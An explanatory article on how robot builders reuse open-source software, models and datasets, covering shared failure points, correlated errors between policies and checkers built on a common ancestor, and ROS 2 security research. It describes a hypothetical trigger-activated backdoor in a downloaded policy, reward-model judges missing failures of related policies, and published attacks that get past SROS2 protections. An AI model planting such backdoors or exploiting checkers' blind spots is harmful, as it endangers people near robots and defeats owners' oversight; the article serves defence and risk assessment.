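# Reusing open-source components in robots: shared failures, security and governance

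## What a robot's software is built from

A component is any reusable part of a robot's software, and an open-source component is one that anyone may download and build into their own machine. For a long time, these components were program code. They now also include trained neural networks, the datasets of recordings used to train them, and the simulation environments where developers test them. The term also covers container images, which bundle programs with everything they need to run. A small team that builds a robot today may write very little of its software. It picks components, connects them and adjusts the result to its own hardware, so a fault in a popular component can appear in many robots at once.

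The SO-101, a desktop arm with 3D-printed parts, is a cheap example. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source library that runs this arm and others, puts the arm's price at about €225. Suppose an SO-101 stands on a table with a camera above it and a laptop beside it, and its owner types "pick up the red cube".

### From the sentence to the gripper

The laptop first reads the arm's current position through a driver, the code that translates between general commands ("turn the elbow to 40 degrees") and the signals used by a particular make of motor. LeRobot builds directly on the manufacturers' low-level code for Feetech and Dynamixel, two brands of low-cost motors.

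LeRobot is a code library, maintained by the company Hugging Face, for recording robot data and for training and running learned controllers. The *LeRobot* project page shows the core loop in three lines of code. The program repeatedly reads an observation (camera images and joint angles), passes it to the policy (the learned controller), and sends the resulting action to the motors. The same three lines work for both the desktop arm and the Unitree G1, a humanoid, because every supported robot has the same interface. Sharing code this way is very convenient, but a mistake in the common code can affect more than one kind of robot.

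The policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. For the cube, it has to be a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and a written instruction. SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), would do. It outputs a chunk of several upcoming movements at a time, so the arm can keep moving during the next calculation. Cadene and colleagues measured an average of 0.1 seconds per calculation on a high-end graphics card and 2 seconds on the processor of a 2021 laptop. The larger π0, with 3.5 billion parameters, never finished within their five-second limit on the laptop. LeRobot therefore lets the owner run the policy on a stronger computer elsewhere and stream the movements to the arm. This solves the speed problem but puts a network connection between the camera and the motors.

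This arm doesn't need what most roboticists call middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's programs, because LeRobot has its own simple layer. A warehouse robot with separate programs for wheels, arm and cameras is more likely to use ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System. Despite the name, ROS 2 runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Ubuntu Linux. The camera program publishes each picture under a named topic, and every program that subscribes to the topic receives it. A lower layer delivers the messages, by default Fast DDS from the company eProsima. eProsima's *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth and 11 Years of Fast DDS* confirms that Fast DDS remains the default in the May 2026 release.

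The Open Source Robotics Foundation (OSRF), also called Open Robotics, maintains ROS, while outside developers and companies contribute packages. Mitsubishi Electric, for example, has an official ROS 2 driver for its MELFA industrial robots, according to the Open Robotics forum. New versions are released in batches. On 7 August 2026, Open Robotics (2026) released 129 new packages, including a driver for Dynamixel motors, and 372 updates for Lyrical Luth, the current long-term version. When an owner runs the routine update command, it installs every update to the packages already on the robot, even if no one has read the changes.

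A ROS 2 robot may also handle the cube the older way. One program finds the cube's coordinates in the picture, and a motion planner such as MoveIt computes a series of joint angles that brings the gripper there without hitting the table. A VLA does both jobs in one network. Cadene and colleagues favour the learned approach because errors add up across separate modules, and because hand-built models work poorly in places such as homes. The planner still has one advantage for whoever has to approve the robot, because an engineer can check the whole path before anything moves, while a VLA produces only the next few movements.

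### Where the policy comes from

Training a VLA from scratch just to pick up one cube would make little sense, so the owner starts with a base model, a pretrained model that others train further to make their own. The owner gets it from a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. Hugging Face runs the best-known hub and publishes SmolVLA there. NVIDIA offers GR00T 1.7, a VLA for humanoid robots, and has connected it to LeRobot. Different VLAs can be built on the same vision-language model.

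The base model was not trained with this table or camera, so the owner records demonstrations. A person moves a second "leader" arm by hand, the SO-101 copies the motion, and the laptop saves the video and joint positions. The number of demonstrations needed varies with the policy. Cadene and colleagues report that ACT, a small policy for a single task, can work well after 50, though it needs retraining whenever the setup changes.

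Fine-tuning, which is further training on the recordings, produces either a complete new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of weight changes that alters the base model's behaviour without replacing it. A complete SmolVLA policy takes up about a gigabyte. Hugging Face's *The physical-AI data loop* (2026) describes a workflow in which the owner runs a command containing the policy's hub name, and the software loads the policy onto the robot. The same command can also load a policy uploaded by a stranger.

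Owners can also train on other people's recordings, which contain movements and a short description of each task. Whoever records the dataset writes these descriptions, and Hugging Face reminds companies in *Releasing physical AI data & models* (2026) that the wording ends up in the prompt of every policy that trains on the data.

The owner can test the policy in a simulator, a program that imitates the robot, the table and the physics, before running it on the real arm. LeRobot supports LIBERO, which has four fixed suites of ten tasks each, and Meta-World, which has 50 tasks. Users can share their own environments through a service called EnvHub. Cadene and colleagues use simulation mainly to compare policies, because it is poor at reproducing tasks that involve a lot of contact between objects. A policy that scores well in simulation may therefore still fail to grip a real cube.

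| Part | Usual publisher | Route to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Motor or robot manufacturer, toolkit developers | With the toolkit, or as a ROS package |
| Middleware | OSRF; eProsima for Fast DDS | apt, Ubuntu's standard installer |
| Motion planner | Open-source projects such as MoveIt | apt |
| Learning toolkit | Hugging Face | pip, from the public Python package index PyPI |
| Base model | AI companies and research labs | Download from a model hub |
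| Fine-tuned policy or adapter | The robot's owner, or any user of the hub | By its name on the hub |
| Training data | Labs, companies, hobbyists | Only indirectly, through the policy that learned from it |
| Simulator | Research groups, NVIDIA, users of the hub | Usually stays on the developer's computer |

These routes are part of the software supply chain, which consists of the people, accounts, build machines and servers through which a component reaches its user. In the cube example, the chain includes the account that uploads LeRobot to PyPI and whoever made the policy. One company can have several roles in the chain. NVIDIA supplies a base model, simulators and a dataset of more than 350,000 real and simulated movement sequences, and The Information's *Hugging Face Is Making A Big Robotics Push* described NVIDIA as the buyer of Hugging Face.

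*Attack surface* is a wider term that covers every place where an attacker can put data, code or a model into a system, including some that involve no download. If the policy runs on a separate server, that server's network port is one such place. The camera's view is another, because an object on the table becomes part of the input data.

### Defects, security flaws and backdoors

An accidental defect is a mistake that causes trouble in ordinary use. In version 0.4.0 of LeRobot, the usual install command did not work for the optional packages behind the π policies and LIBERO, and Hugging Face told users to install from the current source code until the next patch. That defect only delayed people, but a defect in a driver could destroy the arm. Cuarto Poder's *Dan cuerpo a Openclaw* reports that experimenters nearly broke the motors of a LeRobot arm when they entered the wrong settings and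 the motors overheated. This was the users' own error, but if a driver had shipped with those values as its default, every arm using it would have run hot.

A security flaw is usually a mistake too, but it may have no effect for years, until someone exploits it. A flaw in LeRobot's policy server let an attacker who could reach the server over the network run programs on it.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a downloaded policy might pick up a red cube every time unless a blue mug is in view, in which case it swings the arm at full speed.

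Ordinary testing would probably catch the overheating motors, but it would miss the server flaw unless a tester sent the server malicious input, and the backdoor unless a blue mug was on the test table.

### How much reuse there is

Open Robotics' *2025 ROS Metrics Report* records 984,135,185 package downloads for 2025, 85% more than the 531 million in the *2024 ROS Metrics Report*, even though a server move lost most of the data for July. The 2025 report also counts 34,614 packages available through apt and 1,579 companies on the foundation's private list of ROS companies. ROS 2 accounts for 91.2% of downloads, and the older ROS 1 for the rest.

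A billion downloads is not evidence of a billion robots, or even a million. The package manager apt made about 98% of the requests in the October 2025 log of the download server, which the OSU Open Source Lab (2025) hosts. A single address made some 974,000 requests, roughly one every three seconds all month, presumably automatically. The 1.3 million distinct internet addresses in that month are a better but still rough guide to the number of users, because an office behind one address counts once and a laptop that changes networks counts several times. Open Robotics calls its own figures ballpark estimates.

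Learned components have grown faster. AI World's *From the bottom to the top* (2025) counted 1,145 robotics datasets on Hugging Face in 2024 and 26,991 in 2025, which made robotics the largest category there. Text generation came second with about 5,000. By mid-2026 Hugging Face put the number of robotics datasets at 60,000.

Most datasets that hobbyists add are small. Cadene and colleagues count about 9,100 datasets for the SO-100 and SO-101 arms, with an average of 15 recorded episodes each. They count only 588 for the Franka Panda, a far more expensive laboratory arm, but these average almost 1,600 episodes, and people have downloaded them three times as often. The number of datasets therefore mostly reflects how many people share, and much of the reuse is of a few large collections from research labs.

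Model downloads are similarly concentrated. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that the 200 most popular models, 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Using a different cutoff, theCUBE Research reported that 1.5% of the 2.96 million public model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads from January to August 2026. Both statistics cover every kind of model, and robot policies are a small part of the total. One small text model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The figures therefore don't establish that robot builders' downloads are as concentrated as those of the hub's users overall.

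### Why builders reuse

The most obvious reason to reuse open-source components is cost. With LeRobot, a builder can train a policy from scratch in fewer than 100 lines of code and deploy it in fewer than 40. Writing their own drivers, data format and training code would take far longer, and the owner of a €225 arm is unlikely to have the money for it.

Data is harder to replace. Language models could learn from text already on the web, but no comparable stock of robot movements existed, and labs historically kept their recordings to themselves (AI World, 2026). Recording more is slow because a person has to operate the arm for every demonstration. It also takes a lot of storage, since a typical setup records 140 megabytes a second by Hugging Face's estimate, or about half a terabyte an hour. RoboMIND, a public dataset on the hub, holds over 107,000 real movement sequences across 479 tasks,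 more than most small teams could record themselves.

Researchers also reuse components because they want comparable results. Cadene and colleagues note that small differences in how two labs program the same algorithm can change its measured performance considerably, and in robotics, hardware differences add to the variation. Two labs that use the same policy code, data format and LIBERO tasks have a much better chance of telling whose method works. Even a company that can afford to write all its own software has this reason to use shared components, because a score from a private simulator means little to outsiders.

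## Finding the components that many robots share

A dependency graph shows a builder what a particular robot depends on, which download totals cannot do. Each component in the graph is a point, with arrows to whatever it needs. When arrows from several robots, or from several parts of one robot, meet at the same component, that component is a shared failure point, because one fault in it can make all those robots or parts fail together.

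### Drawing the graph

*Running Next-Generation LeRobot Policies using lerobot-robot-ros2-zenoh SDK*, a post on the Open Robotics forum, describes a robot that combines most of the parts introduced so far. Its developers used ROS 2 to connect LeRobot to a ROBOTIS OMY arm, then ran four policies on it with the same training data and tasks. Suppose the owner of such an arm chooses one of the four, VLA-JEPA, and adds Robometer, a model that scores a robot's progress on a task from a recording.

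Starting from what the robot has to do works best, because a list of installed packages doesn't show which ones matter. This arm has to move on command, pick up the right object and record whether the attempt succeeded. The builder lists the components that each function uses directly. Moving requires the motor driver, ROS 2 and the link between ROS 2 and LeRobot. Picking also requires the camera driver and the VLA-JEPA weights, and recording the outcome requires LeRobot and Robometer.

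The builder then adds the indirect dependencies, the components that other components bring with them. LeRobot's developers have done much of this work for the Python code. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), the July release includes an authoritative lock file, which lists exact package versions. On Ubuntu, apt can list what each ROS package requires. The builder will reach some packages by several routes, including PyTorch, the library that does the calculations for the neural networks. PyTorch should appear in the graph once, with all its arrows, because a copy under each function would hide the sharing.

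Package managers don't record where a model came from, so the builder has to manually record the base model, the training datasets and any model that helped label the data. The labelling model is easy to overlook. LeRobot 0.6.0 has a tool that uses a vision-language model to write descriptions into a dataset, and Hugging Face's example command uses Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A policy trained on those descriptions is connected to Qwen even if its base model comes from somewhere else.

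Ancestry arrows should have their own label, because different faults spread along them. If Alibaba withdrew the base model of VLA-JEPA, the arm would keep working, since VLA-JEPA has its own copy of the weights. But that copy could also contain a mistake the base model had learned.

### Ranking the parts

To rank the components, the builder imagines a fault in each one in turn, follows the arrows backwards and notes every function that stops or becomes unreliable. A function with a working substitute survives. For the OMY arm, part of the result would look like this:

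| Component | What depends on it | Effect of a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| LeRobot | Policy, scoring, link to ROS 2 | The arm gets no commands from the policy, and scoring stops |
| PyTorch | VLA-JEPA and Robometer | No picking and no scoring |
| ROS 2 | Motor and camera programs | The arm gets no commands, but Robometer can score old recordings |
| Qwen3-VL | VLA-JEPA and Robometer, by ancestry | Possibly wrong movements and wrong scores in the same attempts |
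| VLA-JEPA weights | Picking | Wrong movements until the owner loads another policy |
| Robometer weights | Scoring | Wrong scores, but the arm still picks |

For a fleet, the builder multiplies each effect by the number of robots that have the component. LeRobot ranks first by number of lost functions, but that count leaves out whether anyone would notice the failure. An arm that receives no commands stands still, so somebody checks it. If the policy and the scoring model misread the same scene, the arm does the wrong thing and the log records a success. This is a reason to rank Qwen3-VL much higher, even though its effect is the least certain of the six.

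### Model family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the ancestry of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the parents that uploaders declared. It finds 191,072 links between a model and a fine-tuned child. Most of these families are wide and shallow. The paper's counts of chains imply that about a fifth of the fine-tuned models (40,922) have a declared grandparent and 10,965 have a great-grandparent, although a few families reach nearly 40 generations.

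Many models in such a tree can share an intermediate model as well as the original base model. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from the base model, and the other 128 all descended through just two of those eighteen. A fault introduced in these two models could reach most of the family, though it would miss most of the base model's direct children.

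Laufer and colleagues could count only the links that people had declared, and many people declare none. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a base-model label on 29.6% of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and a training-dataset label on 7.1%. Some models without a base-model label have no parent, but every trained model learned from some data, so a missing dataset label is always an omission. This gap is serious for robots because, without dataset labels, nobody can list the policies that learned from a popular dataset. IT之家's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026) reports that the two most popular robotics datasets, AgiBotWorld2026 and Open-HumanWAM-50K, each had more than 900,000 downloads in a month.

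A model's configuration file can fill some of the gaps. Hugging Face's main software needs this file to rebuild the network before it loads the weights, so uploaders rarely leave it out. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) reproduce the configuration file of a chatbot on the hub, and its first line names the chatbot's parent, Microsoft's DialoGPT-small. They studied 317,133 language models, more than half of which had no label for how they were derived (by fine-tuning, merging or compression, for example). They predicted the missing labels from the names of the settings in the configuration files and the tags on the hub, which raised the number of chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. These labels are predictions, and a matching architecture suggests shared ancestry but doesn't prove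 it, because two teams can train the same design from scratch.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, reports a survey of 50 people who publish models and 95 who reuse them. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the reusers reported tracing a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Among the reusers, 45.3% named undocumented base models as an obstacle. When they suspected a flaw in a base model, both groups relied more on testing their own model's behaviour than on working out which models descended from that base. The sample is small, and most invitees did not answer. Those who did are probably more interested in the subject than average, so the true rates may be lower.

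### One ancestor for the policy and its judge

The LeRobot 0.6.0 release shows how quickly ancestry converges. Hugging Face added several policies and two reward models, which judge how well a robot is doing. Four of these additions lead back to Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models:

- VLA-JEPA, a policy, builds on Qwen3-VL-2B.
- GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's policy, uses Cosmos-Reason2-2B, which in turn builds on Qwen3-VL.
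- Robometer, a reward model, builds on Qwen3-VL-4B.
- TOPReward, the other reward model, has no weights of its own. It shows a recording to an unmodified Qwen3-VL together with the instruction, and reads off how probable the model makes the word "True".

Someone who traced the origins of GR00T N1.7 back only one step would find an NVIDIA model and might conclude that Robometer evaluates GR00T N1.7 independently.

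Robot owners can use reward models to choose which recorded attempts to train a policy on. Suppose that the policy and the reward model are both built on Qwen3-VL, and that Qwen3-VL confuses a red cube with a red cup under yellow light. The policy picks up the cup instead of the cube, the reward model scores the attempt as a success, and the recording goes into the next round of training. This risk is inferred from the shared base model. Hugging Face doesn't report how often a policy and its reward model fail together.

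The 2B and 4B versions are separate sets of weights, and Laufer and colleagues would count them as two base models. Damage to the 2B file would not affect Robometer. The two versions plausibly share their design, the code that prepares images and much of their training data, so a gap in that data is the fault most likely to appear in both.

Many models outside robotics also derive from Qwen. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives in summer 2026, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. By December the Qwen count had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

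### Whether related models make the same mistakes

The best evidence comes from language models answering test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models that had each answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. A shared architecture added about 8 percentage points and a shared developer about 7.

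In one of their pairs, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which accepts images, and the text-only Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. This fits with Meta having built the image model on the text model. A VLA is built in a similar way, by extending a model that handles images and text so that it also produces movements. Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models. They found that a judge overrates weaker models, especially those related to it, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one.

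*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) likewise found that errors in base models carry over into models fine-tuned from them. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that ancestry is not the main cause of shared errors. Across 15 small models that estimated rough quantities, errors correlated strongly (0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases), and errors were not distinguishably more alike among models from the same family than among the rest.

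Models from different makers can therefore make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, even when their makers and architectures differ.

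Using models that really differ still seems to reduce shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their written answers in pairs, since the combined file is smaller when two texts share more patterns. It then measured how often the models gave the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different scored 0.086. Choosing the most different models roughly halved this agreement, but a good deal remained.

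How much of this carries over to robots is uncertain. *VLM4VLA* (2026) found that a pretrained vision-language model is fundamental to a VLA's ability, which supports the idea that its faults matter too. But in two of the three test environments, a vision-language model's question-answering score had no apparent relation to how well the resulting policy moved a robot. Models that give the same wrong answers may therefore not lead robots to make the same wrong movements. The studies justify testing for shared faults when models have a common ancestor, but they don't quantify the risk.

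### What sharing does to the odds

If each of 1,000 robots has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, an average of 10 fail per day, whether the faults are independent or shared. With independent faults, the standard deviation is about 3, so an operator with 20 spare robots will hardly ever run out. If a single fault shared by all the robots causes every failure, the standard deviation is about 100, because no robots fail on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day.

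Even partial sharing of components can make the number of failures in a fleet vary much more. For n robots with failure chance p and a correlation ρ between the failures of any two, the variance of the number of failures is np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With ρ at 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 3 to about 32. The average failure rate stays the same, so an approver who sees only that figure cannot tell these fleets apart.

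A policy and its checker need a slightly different calculation, because what matters is the chance that both fail on the same attempt. Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from a cause that affects both parts. The chance of a joint failure is then approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the chance that both parts fail together is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. For independent parts it would be 0.0001, so a common cause behind one failure in ten makes joint failure about eleven times as likely. Most of this chance comes from the shared cause, so reducing the checker's separate mistakes would hardly help. Eliminating the separate mistakes of both parts would only lower the chance to 0.001.

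These values are illustrative. The forecasting correlation of 0.77 is not a suitable value for β, because it describes the size of numerical errors, not how often two parts fail together. A builder can get a more useful figure by having a person watch a few hundred attempts, mark the failures, and count how many the reward model scored as successes. The builder can then repeat this on the same tasks with a policy of different ancestry. If the reward model misses 30% of the related policy's failures and 10% of the other policy's, the common ancestor is a likely reason, though one policy's failures may also be easier to spot than the other's.

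### Sharing or deliberate variety

Avoiding popular components altogether would usually be a mistake, because many people test them and each user benefits from the others' checks. For example, when Hugging Face adapted GR00T N1.7 to LeRobot, its developers checked that it gave the same outputs as NVIDIA's original code when given the same inputs. Few owners of a single arm would have done this. NVIDIA counts 3 million robotics developers on its side of the partnership and 16 million AI builders on Hugging Face's, so the potential audience is very large.

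However, few of these people examine the models themselves. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 24.0% of publishers and 14.7% of reusers checked a base model by manual audit or by inspecting its weights. People can't read through billions of weights and spot a mistake as they can with code, so having many users is much weaker evidence of soundness for a model than for code.

Fixes also spread differently through code and models. A correction to LeRobot's code reaches everyone who installs the update, but correcting a base model doesn't fix the policies already trained from the old one, because each has its own copy of the weights, and some backdoors survive further training. Code updates can also miss users who depend on an older model. LeRobot 0.6.0 replaced GR00T N1.5 with N1.7, and Hugging Face told anyone who still needed N1.5 to stay on version 0.5.1, which lacks the hundreds of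 fixes and improvements in the new release.

Deliberate variety means choosing different components for the same job so that one fault cannot disable everything. It lowers performance when the alternatives are weaker. In the OMY test, GR00T N1.7 did best of the four policies, so an operator who spread the fleet across all four would run weaker policies on some arms. Each extra policy also needs its own training, testing and updates, and adds another source that an attacker could compromise.

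Variety also does not reduce the average number of failures. Suppose the operator of the 1,000 robots gives half of them a second policy, and each policy has an independent 1% chance of a fault that stops every robot using it. The chance of losing all 1,000 robots falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least 500 rises from 1% to 1.99%. A hospital that can manage with half its delivery robots should use two policies, but an operator for whom any mass failure is a disaster would do better to spend the money on testing one policy well.

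Different designs also need different monitoring. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, ran two policies, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy, on the same simulated block-pushing task. They had similar success rates, 56.5% and 58%. VQ-BeT tended to fail with jerky, oscillating movements, while Diffusion Policy moved smoothly and then stalled. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a monitor for jerky motion scored 0.88 at predicting VQ-BeT's failures but only 0.41 for Diffusion Policy's. This is evidence that the two policies fail differently, but Gupta doesn't report how often both failed from the same starting position, so it doesn't show whether one would succeed where the other fails.

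The checker is easier to vary than the policy. TOPReward works with any capable vision-language model, so the owner of a Qwen-based policy can replace Qwen3-VL in the checker with a model from another family, after checking which models that one was built from. EVO1, another policy in the LeRobot release, shows why this check matters. It uses InternVL3-1B, and a vision-language model like this usually contains a separate language model with its own history.

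A checker can also work without a learned model. Gupta's most reliable signal was the share of time steps and joints in which the commanded movement changed direction. It scored 0.93 for VQ-BeT, 0.79 for Diffusion Policy and 0.91 for ACT on a simulated two-armed robot. Because this calculation doesn't use the camera images, it cannot inherit a mistake about what is in them. For the same reason, it would miss an arm that moves smoothly to the red cup, so the owner still needs a second check of the scene, preferably with a model not derived from Qwen.

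## Securing the middleware and its packages

Most ROS 2 robots receive their motor commands as ROS 2 messages, so anyone who can send these messages can move the robot. By default, that includes anyone with a computer on the same local network.

### How ROS 2 programs find each other

ROS 2 calls each running program, such as a camera driver or a planner, a node. Nodes find each other without a central directory. The ROS 2 documentation's *Discovery* page explains that a node announces itself on the network when it starts, and running nodes reply with information about themselves so that they can connect. Nodes repeat the announcement periodically so that nodes that start later can also connect. This discovery is usually handled by DDS (Data Distribution Service), a messaging standard that Fast DDS and several competing products implement.

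By default, a ROS 2 node looks for others on every computer in its subnet, typically one office or factory network, according to *Improved Dynamic Discovery* in the ROS 2 documentation. Only nodes with the same domain ID connect, but the ID is 0 unless someone changes it, according to the documentation's *The ROS_DOMAIN_ID* page. The ID prevents accidental interference between neighbouring robots, but an intruder could try every number in the page's recommended range of 0 to 101.

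A stranger with a laptop on this network can list the robot's topics, view its camera feed and publish wheel commands. ROS 2 allows several publishers on one topic, and the receiving node cannot identify the sender of a message. If the laptop sends wheel commands more often than the planner does, the wheels will mostly follow the laptop's commands.

### What the security layer adds

SROS2 is a set of tools for configuring DDS-Security, the optional security part of the DDS standard. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), a paper on the system's design, lists its three functions as authentication, access control and encryption.

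For authentication, the robot's owner creates a certificate authority, which is a pair of keys. The owner uses the private key to sign a certificate for each node, and the other nodes check the signature with the public key. For access control, each node has a signed permission file that lists the topics it may publish or subscribe to. A signed governance file sets rules for the whole domain, such as whether to admit nodes without a certificate. Encryption stops outsiders from reading messages or replaying old ones.

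All these files are in a folder called the keystore. A node's set, called an enclave, contains its private key, its certificate, its permissions, the governance file and two authority certificates. The authority's private key is the most sensitive file, because any program that can read it can admit new nodes and change permissions. The robot doesn't need this key to run, so the documentation's *Understanding the security keystore* suggests keeping it on another machine or on removable media.

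Combining *Setting up security*, the official tutorial, with the documentation's *Deployment Guidelines* gives this procedure:

1. Create the key store on a company computer, not on the robot.
2. Create an enclave for each application, or for each node if their permissions should differ.
3. Write the permission files so that they deny everything not listed, and sign them with the authority's private key.
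4. Copy the public certificates and the necessary enclaves to the robot, preferably as read-only files. Leave the authority's private key behind.
5. On the robot, set three environment variables (settings that programs read when they start). They give the location of the key store, turn security on and set the security strategy to "Enforce".
6. Start each node with the name of its enclave.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong. According to the documentation's *ROS 2 Security* page, security is off by default even when all the files are in place. Without "Enforce", a node that can't find its keys starts anyway, with no protection. If only one node has this problem, someone will probably notice, because that node can't read the others' encrypted messages. But if the path to the key store is wrong for the whole robot, all the nodes start unprotected and communicate normally, so the robot appears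 to work.

### Why many robots run without it

The tutorial secures two demonstration programs in about 15 minutes. A real robot may have dozens of nodes, and a topic missing from a permission file can stop a node from starting. *SROS2* (2022), the paper that presents the tools, acknowledges that the process is still prone to human error, for example when people distribute the access-control files. The tools can draft a policy from the nodes that are running, as an example on ROS Index shows. This saves a lot of typing, but the draft will also grant permissions to any program that should not have been running.

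Security also adds delay and reduces throughput. *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (Sakib, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which developers often disabled the protection for these reasons. Some robots have little time to spare. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) puts the balance control of four-legged robots at 100 to 1,000 cycles per second, which leaves 1 to 10 milliseconds for each cycle.

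Systems that mix DDS products from different vendors are even harder to secure, because secure communication between those products is not supported. Zenoh, an alternative to DDS, needs its own configuration files, which a separate tool generates from the SROS2 policies and keys. That tool can also generate a configuration with only access control, which leaves communication unencrypted unless the owner also sets up encryption.

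### When one robot in the fleet is hostile

In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested how well SROS2 protects against an insider. They assumed that the owner had configured everything correctly but that an attacker controlled one robot, including its valid certificate. The team extracted 23 key communication functions from more than 500,000 lines of ROS 2 code and built a formal model of them. They then checked the model against six security requirements using a model checker, a program that searches for states that break stated rules.

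They found three design flaws in SROS2:

- **Old permission files still worked.** When the owner issued new permissions, SROS2 did not revoke the old ones. A hostile robot could keep a copy of the old file, whose signature was still valid, and load it again.
- **Permissions changed only at a restart.** A node loaded its permissions when it started, so a hostile robot could keep its old access by refusing to restart the node.
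- **The default settings revealed who talked to whom.** Fast DDS signed messages but did not encrypt the part that identified senders and receivers. In a simulated clinic, the attacker used this to infer that one robot was patrolling the nurses' rooms.

A fourth weakness was in the permission files. Most permission files in the official example projects contained more than the node needed, so a robot could learn about other nodes by reading its own file. Developers who copied the examples would have had the same weakness in their own projects.

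Deng and colleagues then tested the three design flaws on three TurtleBot robots running a warehouse program from Amazon. The hostile robot sent false positions for another robot, so the central controller planned that robot's path from the wrong place. The victim hit walls and other robots when its own obstacle avoidance was off, but stopped when it was on. According to the project page, *secure sros2*, the researchers repeated each attack 100 times.

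The ROS 2 team contacted the researchers in December 2021, and by July 2022 the development version included their suggested mitigation, certificate revocation. Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security* confirms that, since the 2022 Humble release, owners can add a list of revoked certificates to an enclave. The process was manual, however, and a robot without the latest list will presumably still accept a revoked certificate. Shorter validity periods would also limit how long old certificates and permission files can be used. The SROS2 tools create an authority certificate valid for ten years, and the sample permission file has the same lifetime.

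### When the tenants share a robot

A robot's own software can also include a hostile program. Xia, Gao and Shi (2025), in *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, found that 45 of 54 open-source ROS 2 projects used packages from outside developers. They call such systems multi-tenant because programs from different parties run side by side. The study assumes an attacker who controls one of these programs, which containers prevent from interacting with the others except through ROS topics.

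A new node normally inherits the restrictions of the node that created it. Xia and colleagues found two ways around this. A node could use internal functions that ROS 2 had left accessible, or call the ordinary command-line tools. Either way, the new node could have a different domain ID or enclave. In a simulated office, a cleaning robot used this method to open a door that only the delivery robot was supposed to control.

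To bypass SROS2, an attacker needs an enclave with the right permissions. But SROS2 checks only that a node's name matches the enclave, so any program that adopts that name can use a leaked enclave. Xia and colleagues recommend tying each enclave to a specific node.

The bridge between ROS 1 and ROS 2 offered a simpler way to bypass ROS 2's security. ROS 1 has no security of its own, and the bridge copies messages between topics with the same name. In a test with a camera, a node without permission for the protected ROS 2 topics created a ROS 1 node, read the camera's images through the bridge and sent the camera a command to flip them. An owner who secures ROS 2 but keeps one old ROS 1 package may therefore have very little protection. The ROS 2 team acknowledged these findings and discussed them at a committee meeting.

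### Flaws in DDS products

The products that implement DDS can also have flaws. In *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) looked for them by fuzzing, or feeding a program large amounts of malformed input, and scanned the internet for publicly reachable DDS services. When his company, Alias Robotics, announced such flaws, Open Robotics objected that they were in individual vendors' products, not in the core ROS libraries or the DDS standard (Robotics 24/7, *Alias Robotics claims to find security flaws in ROS 2*). The distinction determines who has to write the fix, but it matters little to the owner, whose robot needs one of these products to communicate. A DDS service that is open to the internet is a problem even when the product has no known flaw.

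Raw counts of CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of security flaws, are a poor measure of the risk. A message published by Openwall (2024) reports that a batch of ROS 2 entries had vague descriptions and no evidence. Three of the entries cited a paper whose more technical part came from a beginners' tutorial. The core developers, whom nobody had contacted, concluded that the entries were probably not real vulnerabilities.

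### When the intruder is an installed package

Encryption protects a message while it travels between nodes. An installed package runs with the rights of the user who started it, so it can read any key that user can read and may be able to change a message before DDS encrypts it. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019), in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, pointed out that DDS-Security assumes a secure operating system and doesn't keep checking that its files are intact. They exploited this by spying on the encryption library and by altering the file that specifies where the sensitive data is.

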